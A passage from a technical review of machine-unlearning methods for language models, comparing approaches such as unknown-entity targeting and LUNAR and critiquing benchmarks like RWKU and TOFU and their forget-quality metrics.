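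The loss may also be too strict. A latent can count as unknown even if it fires on only 60% of unknown names, as long as it fires on fewer than 20% of known ones. If a layer had five such latents and they fired independently, only $0.6^5 \approx 8\%$ of unknown names would activate all five. Real latents probably tend to fire on the same names, which would raise that figure. Still, the loss pushes every unknown latent up and every known latent down, at every layer. Even an unknown name like Jaime Vasquez would probably not get a loss of zero in the original model. A target that did would look more uniformly unknown than most unknown names, although the stated aim is to make it indistinguishable from them.

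### One hundred famous people

The test uses RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning), a benchmark covering 200 famous people with 13,131 test items. Yamashita and colleagues used 100 of the people. For each person, RWKU has fill-in-the-blank sentences, plain questions, and nine types of adversarial prompts, such as role-playing or asking in another language. The *forget score* is the percentage of these items where the model's output contains the correct answer. The *retain score* is the same measure on related knowledge the model should keep.

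The baselines were gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. Each had three versions, one trained on passages about the person, one on the person's full name and one on the last token of the name. Early stopping, checked every ten epochs, limited the fall in the retain score to 10%. The table shows the new method alongside the most informative baselines.

| Model and method | Blanks | Questions | Attacks | Forget score | Retain score |
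|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 80.7 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Gradient ascent, last token | 71.2 | 66.7 | 58.6 | 65.5 | 83.8 |
| RMU, last token | 56.9 | 49.4 | 64.5 | 56.9 | 83.8 |
| Yamashita and colleagues | 46.2 | 37.9 | 56.3 | 46.8 | 83.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 84.6 | 77.4 | 78.2 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| Gradient ascent, last token | 79.6 | 70.0 | 65.3 | 71.6 | 83.2 |
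| RMU, last token | 78.2 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 75.1 | 82.0 |
| Yamashita and colleagues | 60.4 | 48.2 | 62.6 | 57.1 | 82.2 |

The new method had the lowest forget score on both models, about 10 points below the best baseline on Llama and 14.5 points below on Gemma. General abilities changed little. On Llama, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 65.9 to 65.1, reasoning from 43.1 to 42.9 and truthfulness from 36.5 to 36.1. Llama's largest loss was on TriviaQA, a test of general factual knowledge, from 68.9 to 65.8. Gemma lost 1.9 points on MMLU, 3.5 on reasoning and 3.3 on TriviaQA, and gained 0.8 on truthfulness. Measured variety of wording fell by about 2% on Llama and 1% on Gemma.

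It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from aiming at unknown entities. Yamashita and colleagues attribute RMU's weaker results to its lack of a meaningful destination. But on Llama, RMU lowered the forget score by 24.2 points when it used only the last token of the name, compared with 34.3 for the new method. Moving activations in a random direction at the right token thus achieved about 70% of the effect. On Gemma, RMU lowered the score by only 5 points, compared with 23, which is much better evidence for the choice of direction. The two methods also differ in other ways, since RMU normally works at one layer. A fairer comparison would apply the same hinge loss to randomly chosen latents, but the paper doesn't include one.

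The results on adversarial prompts are less impressive. The original Llama model answered adversarial prompts and plain questions correctly about equally often. After unlearning, it answered 37.9% of the plain questions correctly and 56.3% of the adversarial ones. Adversarial prompts could recover little from a model that had lost the knowledge, so much of it probably remained. On the adversarial prompts, the new method was only 2.3 points better than gradient ascent on the last token for Llama, and 2.7 points better for Gemma.

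Yamashita and colleagues say that the baselines look harmless in the table mainly because early stopping ended training before they did more damage. If most runs had stopped near the 10% limit, the average retain scores would be in the high 70s, but all are above 81. Perhaps the damage came suddenly between two checks, or many runs reached 200 epochs without hitting the limit. In a more detailed test on three people, with scores at every epoch, the new method lowered the forget score while the retain score stayed high, whereas the baselines tended to lower both together.

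### What a stranger would score

With a forget score of 46.8, the model still answers nearly half the questions about the target. This is not clearly a failure, because a model with no knowledge of the person would also score above zero. Some questions are easy to guess, and a sentence with one blank may contain enough other facts to identify the person. The score should be compared with the score for a person the model never knew, but neither the paper nor its appendix gives one.

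Let $g$ be that score. The share of the distance from the original model to the stand-in that the method has covered on Llama is

$$\frac{81.1 - 46.8}{81.1 - g}$$

If $g$, the score for strangers, were 10, the method would have covered 48% of the distance, and if $g$ were 30, it would have covered 67%. It would have covered the whole distance only if $g$ were about 47, which seems unlikely because some of the baselines' models would then have covered almost all of it too. A developer could measure $g$ without retraining by asking the original model the RWKU questions with invented names in them.

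The forget score also doesn't distinguish a refusal from a confident mistake. Two models could both score 46.8 even if one said it had never heard of King and the other invented a career for him. The score therefore can't be used to test the stand-in's prediction that the unlearned model will refuse about as often as the original model does when asked about people it doesn't know.

The results show that the method removes more knowledge than competing methods do, with similar side effects, but they provide little evidence about whether an unknown entity is a good stand-in for the forgotten state. Some correct answers may remain because early stopping ended training too soon, or because the latents capture only part of what makes a person known.

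### Changes in the activations

Yamashita and colleagues also examined the models' activations for 20 targets. They trained each model until its forget score reached zero, or for the full 200 epochs if it never did, instead of using the checkpoints behind the main results. They wanted to see whether knowledge remained in the activations once the model had stopped giving correct answers. This is a reasonable question, but the best activation results therefore don't describe the models that kept their other knowledge.

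Their first measure is the *attribute rate*. They multiply the activation at the last token of the target's name by the matrix that represents the vocabulary, which gives every token a score. They count how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appear in RWKU's passages about the person, ignoring common function words and fragments of words. If 15 of King's top 50 tokens were words from his passages, such as "horror" or "novel", his attribute rate would be 0.30.

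Gradient ascent hardly changed the attribute rate in Llama, even at checkpoints where the model had largely stopped giving correct answers. The new method reduced it substantially, especially in the middle and later layers. This is the best evidence in the paper that the method removes more than the words of the answer, because the attribute rate is not part of the loss. Training changed the recognition latents, and words associated with the person also became less prominent.

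The attribute rate would be more convincing if it were compared with that of an unknown person, such as Jaime Vasquez. Vasquez's rate for words from King's passages would not be zero, because those passages include ordinary words such as "author" and "American" that the model may associate with any novelist's name. Training should aim to bring King's rate to the same level as Vasquez's, because a lower rate could mean that it had removed general associations that a retrained model would still have.

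The other measure is how often the recognition latents fire. At each layer, Yamashita and colleagues took the five known and five unknown latents with the strongest recognition scores. Gradient ascent made the known latents fire less but did not make the unknown latents fire more. The new method did both, except in the early layers, where the methods differed little.

This is much weaker evidence, because the method trains those same latents. In any layer with at least five latents beyond the 0.4 threshold, all five measured latents were in the loss. The result shows that the training worked as intended and that gradient ascent does not have the same effect, but not that the model now processes King's name as it processes a stranger's. Che and Li's experiments on Gemma 2 2B give a reason to doubt that it does, because setting a recognition latent to a normal "unknown" value barely changed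 how often the model abstained. A fairer test would use latents left out of training, or a classifier trained on the full activation to separate known from unknown people.

### Redirecting towards fictitious things

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, move the whole activation instead of selected latents. They run the original model on the forget set and on a *reference set* of prompts that it declines to answer. At a chosen layer, they subtract one average from the other:

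$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{ref}}} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x \in D_f} a(x)$$

They then train the model so that each activation $a$ on the forget set becomes $a + \mathbf{r}$, while activations on the retain set stay the same. One of their reference sets contains 200 questions about fictitious things, including countries, creatures and laws. GPT-4 helped write the questions, and the original model responds to them with an apology for not knowing the answer.

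Suppose, for example, that two forget questions have the activations $(4, 1)$ and $(6, 3)$, with an average of $(5, 2)$, and that the reference average is $(1, 6)$. Then the shift is $\mathbf{r} = (-4, 4)$, which moves the activations to $(0, 5)$ and $(2, 7)$. Their average now equals the reference average, but they are as far apart as before. The activations still contain whatever distinguished one forgotten fact from the other, although the rest of the model presumably processes it differently after the shift.

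Someone who knew $\mathbf{r}$ could therefore try to undo the change by subtracting it. Shen and colleagues tested this on PISTOL, a benchmark of invented contracts between companies. They measured the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the reply. Subtracting $\mathbf{r}$ recovered nothing from Llama 2 7B or Gemma 7B, but raised the share from 0.012 to 0.160 in Qwen2 7B. Their explanation is that training never reaches the shifted activations exactly, so subtracting the vector does not restore the original activations. Skipping the edited layers raised the share to between 0.115 and 0.150 across the three models. Some of that came from single matching words and lucky guesses on questions with two options.

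LUNAR changes very little of the model. Each layer's feed-forward network first expands the activation into a longer vector and then uses a second matrix, the *down-projection*, to shrink it again. Shen and colleagues usually train only this matrix in one layer, and they define the activations above as its output. Since the output is just the input multiplied by the matrix, the best weights have an exact formula:

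$$\widehat{W} = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top A$$

where each row of $H$ is the matrix's input at one token of the forget or retain text, the rows of $A$ are the desired outputs, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Inverting such a large matrix is expensive, so in practice they use ordinary gradient training. The formula is also a reminder of how much they ask of one matrix: it has to shift the forget set while leaving everything else alone, which works only if the inputs for the two sets differ enough.

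To choose the layer, they compare the model's replies with sentences such as "I apologize that I don't have access to this information". They pick the layer whose replies are most similar to these sentences and least similar to unrelated excuses, such as that a request is dangerous. They later use much the same similarity as a measure of success, which they call *refusal quality*, so LUNAR's high scores on it are partly a result of how they chose the layer.

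### Ignorance or refusal

Shen and colleagues also tried a reference set of harmful requests, which a safety-trained model refuses whether or not it has the information. They used each set to remove individual facts the models had learned in pretraining, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*.

| Model | Reference set | Overlap on forgotten facts | Overlap on retained facts | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
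| Llama 2 7B | Harmful requests | 0.000 | 0.981 | 0.694 |
| Llama 2 7B | Fictitious things | 0.000 | 0.986 | 0.654 |
| Gemma 7B | Harmful requests | 0.000 | 0.859 | 0.671 |
| Gemma 7B | Fictitious things | 0.000 | 0.859 | 0.714 |
| Qwen2 7B | Harmful requests | 0.000 | 0.977 | 0.683 |
| Qwen2 7B | Fictitious things | 0.000 | 0.980 | 0.625 |

The two reference sets work about equally well, which makes it harder to cite LUNAR in support of the stand-in assumption. A model's response to a question about an imaginary country might reflect ignorance, but its response to a request for help with a crime reflects safety training. The model declines to answer in both cases. The simplest explanation for the table is that the useful part of $\mathbf{r}$ leads to a refusal, and that it matters little whether the refusal comes from ignorance or caution.

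The table does not prove this. The two vectors might lead to different internal states that happen to produce similar replies. Zero overlap with the correct answer is also the best possible score, so neither reference set could beat the other. Comparing the two vectors, or giving the model a multiple-choice test, might have shown a difference between them.

Shen and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models were worse at admitting ignorance, and that harmful requests made the better reference set for facts learned in fine-tuning, which fits the refusal explanation. Under the stand-in assumption, a developer would accept however the fine-tuned model responds to fictitious things, even if it bluffs. Shen and colleagues instead looked for another source of refusals, because their stated goal is a model that explicitly says it cannot answer. In their main comparison, even a retrained model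 scores far worse than LUNAR.

*UnlearningSoup* (2026), which uses LUNAR as a baseline, describes it as moving activations to regions where the model expresses "unknownness", using a reference set that induces either refusal or unknownness. The choice matters because moving activations towards refusal can have a side effect that is unwanted when the goal is to make one person unknown. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues found that moving forget-set activations along a refusal direction made a model refuse harmless instructions more often than moving them in a random direction did.

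Even the fictitious questions are a poor match for questions about a person. One example in the paper asks for the capital of a country whose name is a string of symbols. The average over such questions reflects their subject and odd spelling as well as the model's ignorance, and LUNAR adds all of this to the activations at every token. The method might test the stand-in better if it used 200 ordinary questions about invented people of the target's type and nationality.

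### Reference prompts and entity signatures in 2026

In *Less is More*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) also move the target's activations towards those of prompts that the model declines to answer, but they define a region as well as a central point. They record the activations for a small set of reference prompts that draw refusals or expressions of uncertainty, then compute the average and the few directions in which these activations vary most. With four directions, the region captured 63% of the variation in one of the two layers they examined and 58% in the other. They then average the target's activations over a short window of tokens around its name.

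Let $\tilde z$ be the difference between this window average and the reference average, and let $\tilde z_{\text{out}}$ be the part of it that lies outside the region. The unlearning loss is, in essence,

$$\|\tilde z\|^2 + 2\,\frac{\|\tilde z_{\text{out}}\|^2}{\|\tilde z\|^2}$$

The first term pulls the target's activations towards the centre of the region, and the second penalises the share of the difference between them that points out of the region. If the difference has a component of length 3 inside the region and one of length 4 outside it, the terms are 25 and $2 \times 16/25 = 1.28$. Other terms keep the model's predictions unchanged outside the window and on prompts about other fictional people, including some with names similar to the target's.

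This method needs no original training data, because Tan and colleagues train on 20 to 30 synthetic prompts that contain the target's name. On TOFU, Llama 2 7B's replies to questions about the forgotten authors overlapped with the correct answers by only 0.058, and the model's general utility fell from 0.623 to 0.598.

Other results suggest that much of the information remained. In Llama 3.2 1B, this method left the highest *extraction strength* of the seven methods Tan and colleagues compared. Extraction strength measures how easily the correct text can still be drawn out of the model, so lower is better. Editing the first or middle layers left it at about 0.49 or 0.50, while editing the last layer reduced it to 0.18. Ferrando and colleagues found the most general recognition latents in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B. A method that works only near the output probably changes how the model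 responds to a name more than whether it recognises the name, although the two models are so different that this comparison is only suggestive. Tan and colleagues also warn that the method may do worse when a text refers to the target by an alias, in another language or only indirectly.

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) share this worry about indirect references, so in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* they look for what is specific to one person in a model's activations. They compute the target's *signature* by averaging activations over many prompts about the target and subtracting the average over prompts about other subjects. While the model runs, a small added component shrinks the part of an activation that points along the signature, but only when that part is unusually large. They then train the model to prefer the replies it gives with this component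 in place, and penalise it for producing the target's name or the original facts.

Unlike Yamashita and colleagues, Mahmood and colleagues take most of their comparison prompts from real people and things, and limit synthetic ones to a tenth. Removing the difference between King and other celebrities would therefore make King resemble an average celebrity, whom the model may still treat as familiar. In Anthropic's account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, treating a name as familiar without having facts about it leads the model to make up answers. Mahmood and colleagues do not test for this, and their extra penalties may prevent it.

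With their method, indirect and adversarial prompts recovered information from Llama 3.1 8B 20.15% of the time, down from 63.89%. For four singers from RWKU, overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.742 to 0.362 on plain questions, but only from 0.788 to 0.601 on fill-in-the-blank sentences, where it was still 0.800 for Taylor Swift. Yamashita and colleagues used 100 people and a different scoring rule, so the numbers are not comparable, but in both studies a good deal of knowledge remained after unlearning. In separate tests, the method also suppressed knowledge of musicians who were not targets.

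Mahmood and colleagues ran LUNAR on the same Llama model, and it did badly. The model still produced the target's name on 56% of prompts, recovery rose from 63.89% to 70.22%, and perplexity on unrelated text, a measure of how poorly the model predicts it, went up by a third. The name count overstates the leakage because LUNAR's refusals often repeat the subject of the question, so "I have no information about Taylor Swift" would count as a leak. It is harder to explain away that adversarial prompts drew out keywords about the target at nearly the same rate after unlearning (16.1%) as before (16.5%). But Mahmood and colleagues also report that LUNAR hardly changed the model's activations, even on prompts about the targets. LUNAR works by moving activations, so this run may simply have failed.

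Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) test LUNAR more fairly in *TULIP*, since William Shen worked on both methods. They had Zephyr-7B forget the hazardous knowledge covered by WMDP's multiple-choice questions. LUNAR lowered accuracy the least of the six methods in both subjects, from 64.7% to 55.3% on biology and from 42.7% to 40.8% on cybersecurity. Such small drops would be expected on a multiple-choice test if LUNAR mainly teaches a model to decline.

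Kim and colleagues think the problem is the use of a single layer. They copied the activation at the last position of the prompt from a model trained on TOFU into a retrained model that had never seen the forgotten authors. The retrained model alone predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, and with an activation copied from a suitable layer it predicted all of them. The answer was therefore already in that activation, and the later layers only converted it into a word. The earliest layer at which this worked varied widely between prompts.

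Kim and colleagues' own method, TULIP, estimates that layer separately for each answer token and trains the activation there to stop pointing towards the token. It uses no unknown entities or examples of refusal. Yamashita and colleagues avoid the single-layer problem by training every layer in turn, but they train at the position of the name, whereas Kim and colleagues train where the answer is about to appear.

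On TOFU, LUNAR's forget quality ranged from 0.00 to 0.64, depending on the model and the number of authors to forget. An example shows why a good refusal can still score poorly when compared with a retrained model. Kim and colleagues asked the models to name a geology author born in Karachi on a certain date. The correct answer was Hina Ameen. The retrained model and the model unlearned with TULIP both made up the name Anaya Jehangir, while LUNAR's model replied that the author's name was not provided.

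## Testing the stand-in against a model that never saw the target

Nobody can retrain a large model without the text about Stephen King, so nobody can check whether the retrained model would answer questions about him the way the original model answers questions about a person it doesn't know. The check is possible for people a model learned about during fine-tuning, because repeating the fine-tuning without them takes little compute. Most work of this kind uses TOFU, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for language model unlearning.

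### A retrained model for the price of fine-tuning

*TOFU* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, made its original models by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 for five epochs on all 200 invented authors. The training data for its retrained models left out 2, 10 or 20 of those authors.

After fine-tuning on all the people in the benchmark, the overlap between Llama's answers and the correct ones rises from 0.36 to 0.98. The base model has no information about these people but still produces over a third of the right words, presumably because a full-sentence answer repeats much of the question. A model without that information should therefore score well above zero on this benchmark. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports that several unlearning methods score far below the retrained model on overlap because their replies are mostly nonsense.

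### Truth ratio and forget quality

To measure whether a model still favours the truth, TOFU compares the probability of a correct answer with that of wrong ones. For each question $q$, GPT-4 writes a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and five false answers $\hat a$ that follow the same sentence pattern. The *truth ratio* is

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

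where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and the exponent keeps long answers from losing merely because they are long. One question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and one of the false answers says romance. If the paraphrase scores 0.6 and the false answers average 0.3, the ratio is 0.5. A model that knows the author has a low ratio on most questions. For a model that doesn't, the ratio is above or below 1 depending on whether the truth happens to be a likely guess.

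*TOFU* uses this ratio instead of a plain probability because two models retrained with different random seeds can assign different probabilities to the same answer, even though neither was trained on data about the author.

The next step compares two models, one unlearned and one retrained, across all the questions about the missing authors. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test asks, for every possible value, what share of each model's ratios are at or below it. The test statistic $D$ is the largest difference between the two shares. Suppose there are only five questions:

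| Model | Truth ratios, sorted |
|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.4, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 2.0 |
| Unlearned | 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 |

Four of the unlearned model's five ratios are at or below 0.9, compared with two of the retrained model's five. The difference between these proportions is $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$. No other threshold gives a larger difference, so $D = 0.4$. The unlearned model's ratios are lower overall, which suggests that it still leans towards the truth.

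Forget quality is the p-value of this test. When both models answer the same $n$ questions, the formula in TOFU's appendix reduces to

$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

A high forget quality means that the test did not find a difference, and a test with few questions can miss a large one. With five questions, $D = 0.4$ gives a p-value of about 0.9, which would count as excellent forgetting, while with 400 questions the same difference gives about $3\times 10^{-28}$. With two missing authors, and so 40 questions, $D$ can be as large as 0.30 before the p-value drops below 0.05. With 20 missing authors, and so 400 questions, the limit is 0.10.

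This makes results on the smallest forget set hard to interpret. None of the four baseline methods in *TOFU* reached a forget quality of 0.05 on that set, even after ten epochs, so the test can detect a bad method. Later in 2024, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reported 0.99 on the same two authors, which is a large improvement but was measured on only 40 questions.

The test also compares the ratios without matching them by question. Two models could assign the most probability to different false answers on every question and still get a perfect score, as long as their ratios had the same distribution. If a retrained model rated Berlin as Wilhelm Wattenbach's most likely birthplace and an unlearned one rated London, and both were wrong, forget quality could be unaffected by the difference.

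### Two models that have never heard of the author

*TOFU* compares each retrained model with the untouched base model on questions about the missing authors. Neither model was trained on any text about these authors. The paper uses the comparison only to check its metric, but it also bears on the stand-in assumption. According to the caption, the test cannot distinguish the two models, but the p-value is below the paper's own threshold of 0.05 in two of the three cases. The values of $D$ below are calculated from the published p-values using the formula above, assuming that each test used all the questions about the missing authors.

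| Authors missing | Questions | p-value, base model against retrained | Implied $D$ | $D$ at which p drops to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.165 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.030 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.0031 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The one comparison that passes has the largest difference of the three. It passes because there are too few questions.

Two models can be equally ignorant of a person and still respond differently to questions about that person. The retrained model learned from 180 other authors how answers in this benchmark sound and what sort of detail they contain, and it applies this to people it doesn't know. The responses to unfamiliar names should therefore come from the original model after all its fine-tuning, as the stand-in assumption requires, and not from the base model, which hasn't learned these patterns.

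A second, more encouraging check in the same appendix compares retrained models with one another on authors that neither was trained on, and the p-values range from 0.77 to 0.99. One model in each pair was trained on up to 18 more authors than the other, much as the original model was trained on more authors than a retrained one. The result suggests that the model gap, which is how differently the original and retrained models respond to the same unknown name, is small on TOFU. It doesn't establish this, because some of the comparisons involve only two authors and the test ignores which wrong answer each model is most likely to give.

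### Retrained models make up answers

Tables from Shen and colleagues suggest that a retrained model makes up answers to questions about what it never learned, although they write that it "explicitly and lively communicates its inability to respond". On PISTOL, the benchmark of invented contracts, they asked for the effective date of a contract between Wnzatj SAS and Jzrcws SA, which was 06-02-1998. The retrained model answered 05-09-2002, which they labelled a hallucination. The model produced by their method, LUNAR, responded that it could not determine the date.

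The refusal-quality scores agree with this example:

| Model | PISTOL, retrained | PISTOL, LUNAR | TOFU, retrained | TOFU, LUNAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.355 | 0.677 | 0.429 | 0.608 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.358 | 0.701 | 0.425 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.356 | 0.640 | 0.402 | 0.609 |

These numbers measure how similar a reply is to a set of refusal phrases, so 0.355 doesn't mean that the retrained model refused 35.5% of the time. On PISTOL, the Llama models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO scored 0.353 and 0.352, and in the contract example both also made up a date. A reply that contains only an invented date probably scores about 0.35. The retrained model may therefore have refused hardly any of the questions, although a similarity score can't give the exact rate. For TOFU, Yuan and colleagues reported a direct count, a hallucination rate of 74%.

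Shen and colleagues also report a *deviation score*, which combines errors on the forget and retain sets:

$$100\times\sqrt{(\text{overlap on forget set})^2 + (1-\text{overlap on retain set})^2}$$

A lower score is better, and the best possible score requires no overlap with the forgotten answers. On PISTOL, retraining Llama 2 7B scored 34.1 and LUNAR scored 7.8. If the retrained model answered every retained question perfectly, its 34.1 would mean an overlap of 0.34 with answers it had never seen. Some dates and sums are similar enough that a made-up answer shares a word with the real one. Since exact retraining scores worse than an approximation of it, the score doesn't measure closeness to the retrained model. The score is defensible if the goal is a clear refusal, the other meaning of "forgotten", but it can't support a claim to imitate retraining.

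An original model fine-tuned on invented contracts would very likely also make up a date when given two new company names. The stand-in and the retrained model would then give the same kind of answer, and LUNAR's answer would differ from both.

### One substitute name or twenty

Liu and colleagues come closer to testing name substitution itself, because they applied it to TOFU and measured forget quality. They replaced book titles as well as author names, because the original model could recognise Hina Ameen from a title such as *Shale Stories*. GPT-4 supplied titles with a similar meaning, such as *Slate Tales*. A reader who had never heard of either book would guess that both relate to rocks, and a model that has forgotten Ameen should do the same.

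They also found a way around a weakness of substitution, which is that changing a name leaves the tokens before it unchanged. A model not trained on the book should give "Stories" a low probability after "Shale". To get that probability, they gave the original model the substituted first word, "Slate", and recorded the probability it assigned to "Stories" as the next word. They did the same with first and last names. This fixes the problem within a name, but not where a whole name is the answer to a question.

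When the models had to forget 20 authors, the versions with one substitute name and with 20 had the best forget quality of the methods compared. Most of the others stayed below 0.05. Both versions also kept their knowledge of other authors without any retain data. With ten authors to forget, NPO had higher forget quality but did more damage elsewhere.

The version with one name was closer to the retrained model than the version with 20, although using more names led to fewer fabrications on Liu and colleagues' other benchmark. Both results have the same cause, which an invented example can show. Suppose the possible genres are historical fiction, romance, crime, horror, poetry and fantasy, and the correct answer is historical fiction. For any one unfamiliar author, the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the genre it associates with the name and 0.1 to each of the others.

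| Source of the probabilities | Historical fiction | Average of the five wrong genres | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name that suggests romance | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| A name that suggests historical fiction | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Average over six names, one for each genre | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1.0 |

A retrained model is given only the target's own name and favours one answer to each question. Over many questions, its truth ratios are a mixture of 1.8 and 0.2, as are those of a model trained on a single substitute. A model trained on the average over substitutes favours no answer, so its ratio is always 1.0. If one in six of the retrained model's guesses is right, five sixths of its ratios are above 1.0, while none of the averaged model's are. The test would give $D = 5/6$ and reject the averaged model.

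Liu and colleagues found a milder version of this. With 20 names, more of the truth ratios were close to 1 than with the retrained model or the one-name version, whose ratios were more extreme. Models with random weights probably fail for a similar reason. Nothing in random weights favors one answer over another, so their ratios should also cluster near 1. The appendix to *TOFU* lists a high p-value as the expected result when comparing such a model with a retrained one, but with 20 missing authors the p-value was about $2\times 10^{-19}$. The main text notes that a model that outputs gibberish can score high on forget quality, since some of the checkpoints damaged by gradient ascent came very close to the retrained model. The benchmark therefore always reports general ability next to forget quality.

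Averaging therefore makes the model more cautious by removing the confident guesses that a retrained model would make. A developer who wants to match retraining should use one name. Picking a name at random for each training example may not help much, because training on different guesses also pushes the model's probabilities towards the average, unless the model sees each question with only one of the names.

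The success of the one-name version is indirect evidence for the stand-in assumption. Its training signal was very nearly the original model's response to an unknown name, and the resulting model resembled the retrained model more than most alternatives did. But Liu and colleagues measured the trained model rather than the training signal, and they reported results from the epoch with the best forget quality. A training signal that was somewhat off could still produce a model close to the retrained one at some epoch. Forget quality also could not show whether the substitute had suggested the right genre for each author.

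### The direct test

No unlearning is needed to test the stand-in. A researcher could put the same questions to the retrained model with the target's name in them and to the original model with a fresh name in them, then compare the responses. TOFU makes this affordable:

1. Make the original model, a retrained model that misses 20 authors, and a second retrained model with another random seed.
2. For each of the 20 missing authors, choose several fresh names that suggest the same language and sex.
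3. Put the fresh names into the questions, and replace book titles and anything else that identifies the author.
4. Record replies and next-token probabilities for the retrained model with the real name, the retrained model with the fresh names, and the original model with the fresh names.
5. Compare them question by question.

The fresh names need to come from outside TOFU. Yamashita and colleagues use Jaime Vasquez as their unknown entity, but he is one of the fictitious authors in TOFU. A model fine-tuned on the whole benchmark has learned about him as thoroughly as about the target, and it would answer questions about him from his invented biography.

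Two models that begin their replies differently soon stop predicting the same text, so comparing their probabilities takes care. The usual remedy is to give both models the same answer, changing only the name, and compare their predictions at each word after the name. The researcher should use several answers, including false ones. If the true answer is Rantzau, a test on that answer alone would not show that one model favors Berlin and the other London.

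Comparing the three sets of responses separates the name gap from the model gap, and the second seed shows how much two retrained models differ when only the seed changes. The stand-in passes if its total error is no larger than that difference. If the name gap is large and the model gap is small, as TOFU's comparison of retrained models suggests they will be, the researcher needs better names. A large model gap would be a more serious problem because no choice of name could fix it.

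FAME, the benchmark of 1,000 invented actors, may be even better suited to the test. Savelli and colleagues divide the actors into non-overlapping retain, forget and test groups. Fine-tuning on the retain and forget groups produces the original model, and fine-tuning on the retain group alone produces the retrained one. Neither model has seen the actors in the test group, whose names were generated for the same five languages and whose questions cover the same 20 topics. A researcher could measure whether the original model invents a street address for an unseen German actor as often as the retrained model invents one for a forgotten German actor, and whether the two models name the same cities most often.

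### Why fine-tuned knowledge may mislead

A good result on TOFU or FAME would not show that the stand-in works for someone as famous as Stephen King. *TOFU* describes its restriction to fine-tuned knowledge as a deliberate limitation, because it lets researchers control exactly how often a model sees each author. But that control also removes most of what makes a famous person hard for a model to forget.

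A TOFU author exists only in 20 questions and answers, all in one format, so leaving them out of training removes everything about that author. A model retrained without the texts that name Stephen King would still learn something about him from other texts, and it would also learn less about horror fiction. Both effects are almost absent from TOFU, so it is likely to make the stand-in look better than it would for King, though perhaps not better than for an obscure person with one web page.

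TOFU probably understates how often a retrained model would refuse to answer, because the benchmark's fine-tuning encourages models to make up answers. Its retrained models are therefore poor evidence that a commercial chatbot retrained without King would make up his life story.

Benchmarks built on real people lack a reference model that never saw the target. Liu and colleagues created theirs because removing knowledge learned by fine-tuning on fictitious documents may not resemble removing pretrained knowledge, but they had no model pretrained without data about the 100 people in their benchmark. RWKU, which Yamashita and colleagues used, has none either. In *Unilogit*, Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025) shade part of their RWKU chart as a "plausible desired region", openly acknowledging that the right answer is a guess.

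Removing this tension would require two models pretrained on the same text, except that one model's data also includes text about certain people. Researchers could build such a pair by filtering a real person out of the training data or by adding invented people to it. Filtering keeps the connections that make the case realistic, but someone has to find every relevant document. Adding invented people gives exact control, and the same tool can generate more people who appear in neither model's data. The additions would have to include reviews, passing mentions and texts that describe a person without naming them, or the experiment would repeat TOFU's main weakness at much greater cost.

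The models in such pairs can be smaller than commercial ones. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, for example, compares its model with one retrained without the Harry Potter books. Testing the stand-in on such a pair would require one extra measurement, the original model's response to the same passages with unfamiliar names in them. Small models contain less information about everybody, so the trend across model sizes would matter more than any single result.

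### Guessing the retrained model's probabilities

An unknown entity is only one way to estimate what a retrained model would predict. Vasilev and colleagues use a rule that involves no other names. At each token of the forget set, it takes the current model's probabilities, cuts the true next token down to $1/|V|$, where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and scales up the rest:

$$\tilde p_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_{\text{true}}}\left(1-\frac{1}{|V|}\right) \quad\text{for every other token } i$$

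The model trains towards these labels, then computes new ones from its updated state. The idea is that the retrained model should match the current model on everything except the target.

Suppose the model completes "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in" with Rantzau at 0.70, Berlin at 0.12, London at 0.01 and other words at 0.17. Reducing Rantzau almost to zero and rescaling the rest gives Berlin 0.40, London 0.03 and other words 0.57. These predictions still reflect that the name is German, which they wouldn't if "Paul Marston" had replaced it. But Wattenbach was a professor in Berlin, so the model may favour Berlin because of something it was supposed to forget about him, which couldn't happen with a German name it had never seen.

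The rule also treats every token alike, as Vasilev and colleagues acknowledge. If the text continues "in the town of", the label gives "the" almost no probability. A retrained model would give it a high probability, as would the original model when reading about a stranger, so the unknown entity is clearly the better guide for ordinary words.

This work is useful for testing the stand-in because it checks its labels against a model retrained without the forget set. The researchers took 100 samples from the forget set of MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC articles, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the labels and the retrained model's predictions. For comparison, they measured how far the original model was from the retrained one before any unlearning.

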